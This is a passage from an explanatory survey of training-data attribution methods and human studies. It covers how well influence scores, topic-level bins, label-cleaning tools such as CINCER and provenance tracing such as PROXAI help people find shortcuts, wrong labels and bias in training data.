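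An example-based explanation can't help a reader much in such a case, because even if a score correctly picked out the most influential number sequence, nothing in that sequence would suggest owls. Records of where each example came from may be more useful. In the OLMo 2 data, deleting everything from four source models worked better than deleting the individual pairs with the highest scores.

### Scoring topics and formats instead of documents

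Grouping documents also makes pretraining data easier to inspect. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of Dolma3 support different abilities of OLMo 3 7B. A classifier assigned each web document one of 24 topics, such as literature, and one of 24 formats, such as documentation or a question-and-answer forum. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of the 576 topic-format bins and scored about 5.7 million in total by comparing compressed gradients.

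A bin's score for a test is the average over all its documents and all the test's questions:

score of bin k = average of s(j, q) over documents j in bin k and questions q

As with averaging over training runs, this removes much of the random noise in the individual scores, but not errors that all the documents in a bin share.

Matlin and colleagues used four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of the MMLU test cover knowledge of social science and of science and mathematics. SocialIQA's scores across the 576 bins had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those for any other test, while scores for the other three correlated much more closely with one another. Literature, social life and customer support helped with SocialIQA but not with the others, which depended more on technical documentation.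 The bin with the highest score for SocialIQA was literature in the format of customer support, which a person would probably not have guessed.

To check the scores, the researchers briefly trained the model further to make it worse at predicting chosen documents, a form of machine unlearning. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones. For SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents clearly lowered accuracy more. The evidence for this effect was weak for science and mathematics knowledge, and there was no significant effect for social science. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents typically did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones.

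The check therefore supports the scores for one of four tests. Because the random documents came from the same topic, the check tests the choice of documents within a topic more directly than the ranking of topics.

The bins were also the same size in the sample but not in the full collection. A bin's average measures the effect of a typical document, so a common kind of text with a low average could still have a larger total effect than a rare kind with a high one. Anyone deciding what to remove from a pretraining set would need to multiply each bin's average by its number of documents in the full collection.

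A team could use the same approach to look for faults. Matlin and colleagues computed separate scores for the questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. Literature in the customer-support format had the strongest link to correct answers in both reasoning tests and to wrong answers in both knowledge tests. Deleting that bin to improve the model's factual knowledge could therefore damage its social reasoning, so the team would need to test both abilities after retraining.

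## Whether people recognise a fault from the examples they are shown

An inspection can fail because the method ranks other examples above the faulty ones, or because the reader sees the faulty ones and doesn't notice what is wrong with them. If a list contains 80% of a dataset's wrong labels and the reader recognises 70% of those, the team corrects only 56% of the total.

Most experiments measure only the ranking of training examples. Koh and Liang, for example, simulated the person checking the Enron emails and assumed they would spot every wrong label. *LoRIF* used a language model to judge whether its top-ranked training texts were useful for human inspection, with 1,000 queries per model. The judge rated how relevant each text was to the query, but a relevant text may contain no fault that a reader could see.

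### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations reveal a model's shortcut to someone who doesn't already know about it. It gives the example of an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

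The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned to use this mark as a shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the marked class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10% to that class.

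They tested three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with sample images. The third kind ranks training images with influence functions. Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations in three ways:

| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
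|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | The faulty model's explanation of a marked image and an ideal one that contains only the mark | Whether a reader could confirm a suspected shortcut |
| Cause for concern | Both models' explanations of unmarked images | Whether anything would alert a reader who doesn't know about the mark |
| False alarm | Both models' explanations of marked images | Whether a normal model would look faulty |

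Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they often highlighted it for the normal model too. They rarely revealed the blur.

When the test image had the mark, the faulty model's list of training images contained more marked images than the other model's, but the lists did not differ significantly when the test image was unmarked. To notice the fault, a reader would therefore have to choose a marked test image, which is unlikely unless they already suspect the mark. The faulty model's lists could also look more trustworthy, because more of their images came from the test image's own class.

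This comparison has two weaknesses. Adebayo and colleagues counted only how many top-ranked images came from the correct class, so they could have missed a difference that a person would see. They also computed influence on a simpler model trained to imitate the network. In the earlier InfEmbed experiment with bone X-rays, unmarked test images did lead to marked training images, although a reader still had to notice the mark.

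Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a model before. Only some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
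|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw influential images rated the faulty model lower than people who saw only predictions did. But they rated the normal model lower by the same amount, so the images seem to have made them more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model, which makes sense because those scores identify the shortcut. The ratings measure only indirectly whether people recognised the fault, since someone could distrust a model without knowing what was wrong with it.

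*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more positive, concluding that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. However, it evaluates the explanations rather than people's use of them, and people can overlook evidence of a shortcut that an explanation contains.

### What people notice in examples

People can miss a pattern even when it is much more obvious than a small tag. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) describes three online experiments with 769 people and a prototype system for recognising emotions in faces. Some participants saw training images in which all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones were Black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants did not notice bias. Black participants were more likely to notice it, but often only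 when the unhappy faces were Black.

The researchers asked whether the system treated racial groups equally, so some people may have seen the pattern without realising that it would affect the system. Participants were much more likely to perceive bias when the system made more mistakes on one group. Showing each group's error rate alongside the training examples may therefore help readers.

Naturally occurring weaknesses are also hard to identify from pictures. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied an object detector with no planted faults. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 test images and described a group on which they thought the detector did badly. The students did not know which sets Domino or PlaneSpot had chosen and which were random mistakes.

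The researchers then looked for new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions. Of those tested, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant.

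Descriptions that matched most of the images were no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot sets that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. This can happen because the algorithms look for mistakes. If a detector finds 90% of the giraffes standing near trees, a large dataset may still contain 20 that it missed, and a set of those 20 would look like a clear weakness.

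Examples can also make a mistake seem more reasonable. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, asked 349 people to rate a network's classifications of handwritten digits. Some people saw the three nearest training images, and others unrelated digits. On a five-point scale, people rated wrong classifications as slightly more correct when they saw the nearest images (1.82 against 1.62 in one experiment and 1.40 against 1.24 in the other). Both groups' ratings were still very low, so most people recognised the mistakes. Ford and colleagues suggest the examples showed that the network was working consistently from misleading training data. If so, some participants may have understood what caused the mistakes.

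The way examples are presented affects how well people spot a classifier's mistakes. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) asked people to judge whether a classifier's answers were right, with about 60 participants for each kind of explanation on each of two image datasets. Participants rejected wrong answers more accurately when the system marked matching parts of the test and training images than when it showed plain nearest neighbours. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found that heatmaps alone were no more effective than nearest training images.

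People did well at a task where they could judge each example separately. In *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (2018), ten people used a classifier's output to clean a version of MNIST with 3,330 planted wrong labels. All ten greatly improved the dataset, and they found wrong labels that had been in MNIST from the start. But almost anyone can read a handwritten digit, so the result is weak evidence about harder labels.

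Of these studies, only the one by Adebayo and colleagues showed people training examples ranked by influence. The others used nearest neighbours, ordinary training images, test images or a classifier's output. The earlier study of planted shortcuts in film reviews also used influential examples, but had only nine participants. So there is very little direct evidence on how well people find data faults from influence rankings.

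Developers also seem to make little use of these rankings. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in areas such as health and recruitment. None had heard of tracing predictions to training examples. In a later survey, 31 developers chose how many examples they wanted to see when investigating a mistake. They chose ten, the maximum available, about 64% of the time, and nobody chose just one.

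### Asking about two examples at once

A system can make a fault easier to recognise by showing people a specific conflict in the data. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2021) introduces CINCER, which does this for datasets that grow one example at a time. It shows an annotator a suspicious new example beside the existing training example that most contradicts it, and the annotator can correct either label or both.

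CINCER first takes the probability the model gives to its predicted class and subtracts the probability it gives to the new example's label. If a new digit is labelled "7", but the model gives "1" a probability of 0.75 and "7" only 0.15, the difference is 0.60. This is above the threshold of 0.2 used in the experiments, so CINCER treats the digit as suspicious.

CINCER then searches the training images labelled "1" for the image z with the highest value of

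−∇L(z_new)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the influence formula with the Fisher information matrix, F, in place of the Hessian. F never has negative curvature. The chosen image is the one whose removal should most increase the predicted probability that the new digit is a 7. If that image is a 1, the new digit is probably mislabelled. If it is a 7 with the wrong label, correcting the label removes one reason the model wrongly flagged the new digit.

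Limiting the search to the predicted class makes the conflict easier to understand, but the two images may still look quite different. Teso and colleagues suggest also requiring the second image to resemble the first.

In tests on text, images and tables with 20% of the labels changed at random, CINCER corrected 33% to 80% more labels than two alternatives, one that asked only about new examples and another that deleted the conflicting example instead of correcting it. It detected about 75% of the wrong labels, against 50% for the other methods, and only about 5% of its questions involved two correct labels. Choosing the nearest neighbour as the second example produced less accurate models, even on a dataset where it led to as many corrections.

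The annotators were simulated, so these results show the benefit of asking about a second example, but not whether seeing it helps a person decide correctly. The second example might mislead a real annotator, much as nearest neighbours made wrong digit classifications seem slightly more correct. CINCER may also work less well on repeated errors, so Teso and colleagues suggest extending it to groups of examples.

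### Following a fault back through data preparation

A reader may see that a record is wrong without knowing what caused the error. Developers interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues mentioned problems such as outdated records and measurements in the wrong units. If a height of 1.8 appears in a column of centimetres, someone may have mistyped it, or a script may have converted a whole batch to metres, in which case correcting that one record would not fix the script.

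Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026), in *PROXAI*, present a system that traces suspicious data back through the steps that prepared it:

1. PROXAI divides the preparation script into operations and adds a short description of each.
2. It runs the script and compares the data before and after each operation. From this it builds a provenance graph, which records where each table, row and value came from.
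3. After training, it finds influential training examples with influence functions or TracIn, and important features with a method called SHAP.
4. The user selects one of these examples or features and follows it back through the graph, or asks about it in ordinary language. PROXAI then retrieves the relevant operation and its code.
5. The user corrects the code, runs the script again and checks whether the model has improved.

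The demonstration uses census data and a script with 14 feature transformations. The model was 99.8% accurate on the training data but only 30.75% accurate on the test data. SHAP showed that it relied far too heavily on the "relationship" column. The provenance graph led to a line of code that had filled this column from the label, so the model's input contained the answer. Correcting the line raised test accuracy to 82.54%.

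Lazzaro and colleagues deliberately kept this case simple, and it starts from an important feature instead of influential training examples. The case shows how the parts of the system fit together, but not whether the system would help developers find faults faster. The approach is most promising when the influential records share an operation, because the team can then correct every record it affected.

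### Common mistakes when reading examples

Readers can easily find a pattern that means nothing. Suppose someone looks at ten photographs chosen at random from a training set and considers 20 unrelated features, each present in 30% of the set. There is about a 62% chance that at least one feature appears in six or more of the ten photographs.

A pattern may also be about as common in a sound model's explanations as in a faulty model's. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (Tong and Kagal, 2020) examined heatmaps from networks that distinguish doctors from nurses. When all the doctors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, 19% of the heatmaps suggested gender bias, for instance by highlighting a face, compared with 16% when the training data were balanced. A few suspicious heatmaps would therefore reveal very little without a model trained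 on balanced data for comparison.

Mixing in random examples without telling the reader helps prevent this mistake. The reader first proposes a pattern from one set of flagged examples. A colleague then shuffles ten new flagged examples with ten random ones that have the same labels, and the reader marks those that fit the pattern. If the reader marks seven flagged examples and two random ones, the pattern is probably more common among the flagged examples, since chance alone would favour them at least that strongly only about 3% of the time. The team still has to test whether the pattern affects the model.

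Another mistake is to stop at the first plausible explanation. Developers in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues tended to choose a remedy that fitted their existing idea of the cause. For example, those who thought the training images lacked variety suggested collecting more. Other people may see something different in the same examples. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, three students looked at each Domino or PlaneSpot set. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the sets, and each gave a different description for 30%.

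Several people should each write down their explanation of the fault before discussing it. They can then look for cases that contradict each explanation. If the explanation is that a detector misses giraffes near trees, for example, they can look for giraffes near trees that it found. They should then test the explanation on a large enough sample of new data, because with only 15 images the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 13 percentage points. When Paulo and colleagues tested the explanation that bad advice was influential because it was blatantly wrong, it proved unconvincing.

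Readers may also lack the knowledge to recognise a fault. When Jørgensen and colleagues showed the most harmful chest X-rays, they marked the ones whose labels they had changed. Wrong labels in real data have no such marks, and a layperson would be more likely to notice an odd artefact than a missed diagnosis.

Specialists should check such labels, preferably without first seeing the current label or the model's prediction, which could influence their judgement. At least two should work independently, with the option to answer "cannot tell". The team can also include some cases with known wrong labels to estimate how many errors the specialists miss. For faults that affect a particular group, it makes sense to include readers from that group, since Black participants in the emotion experiments were more likely to notice the bias.
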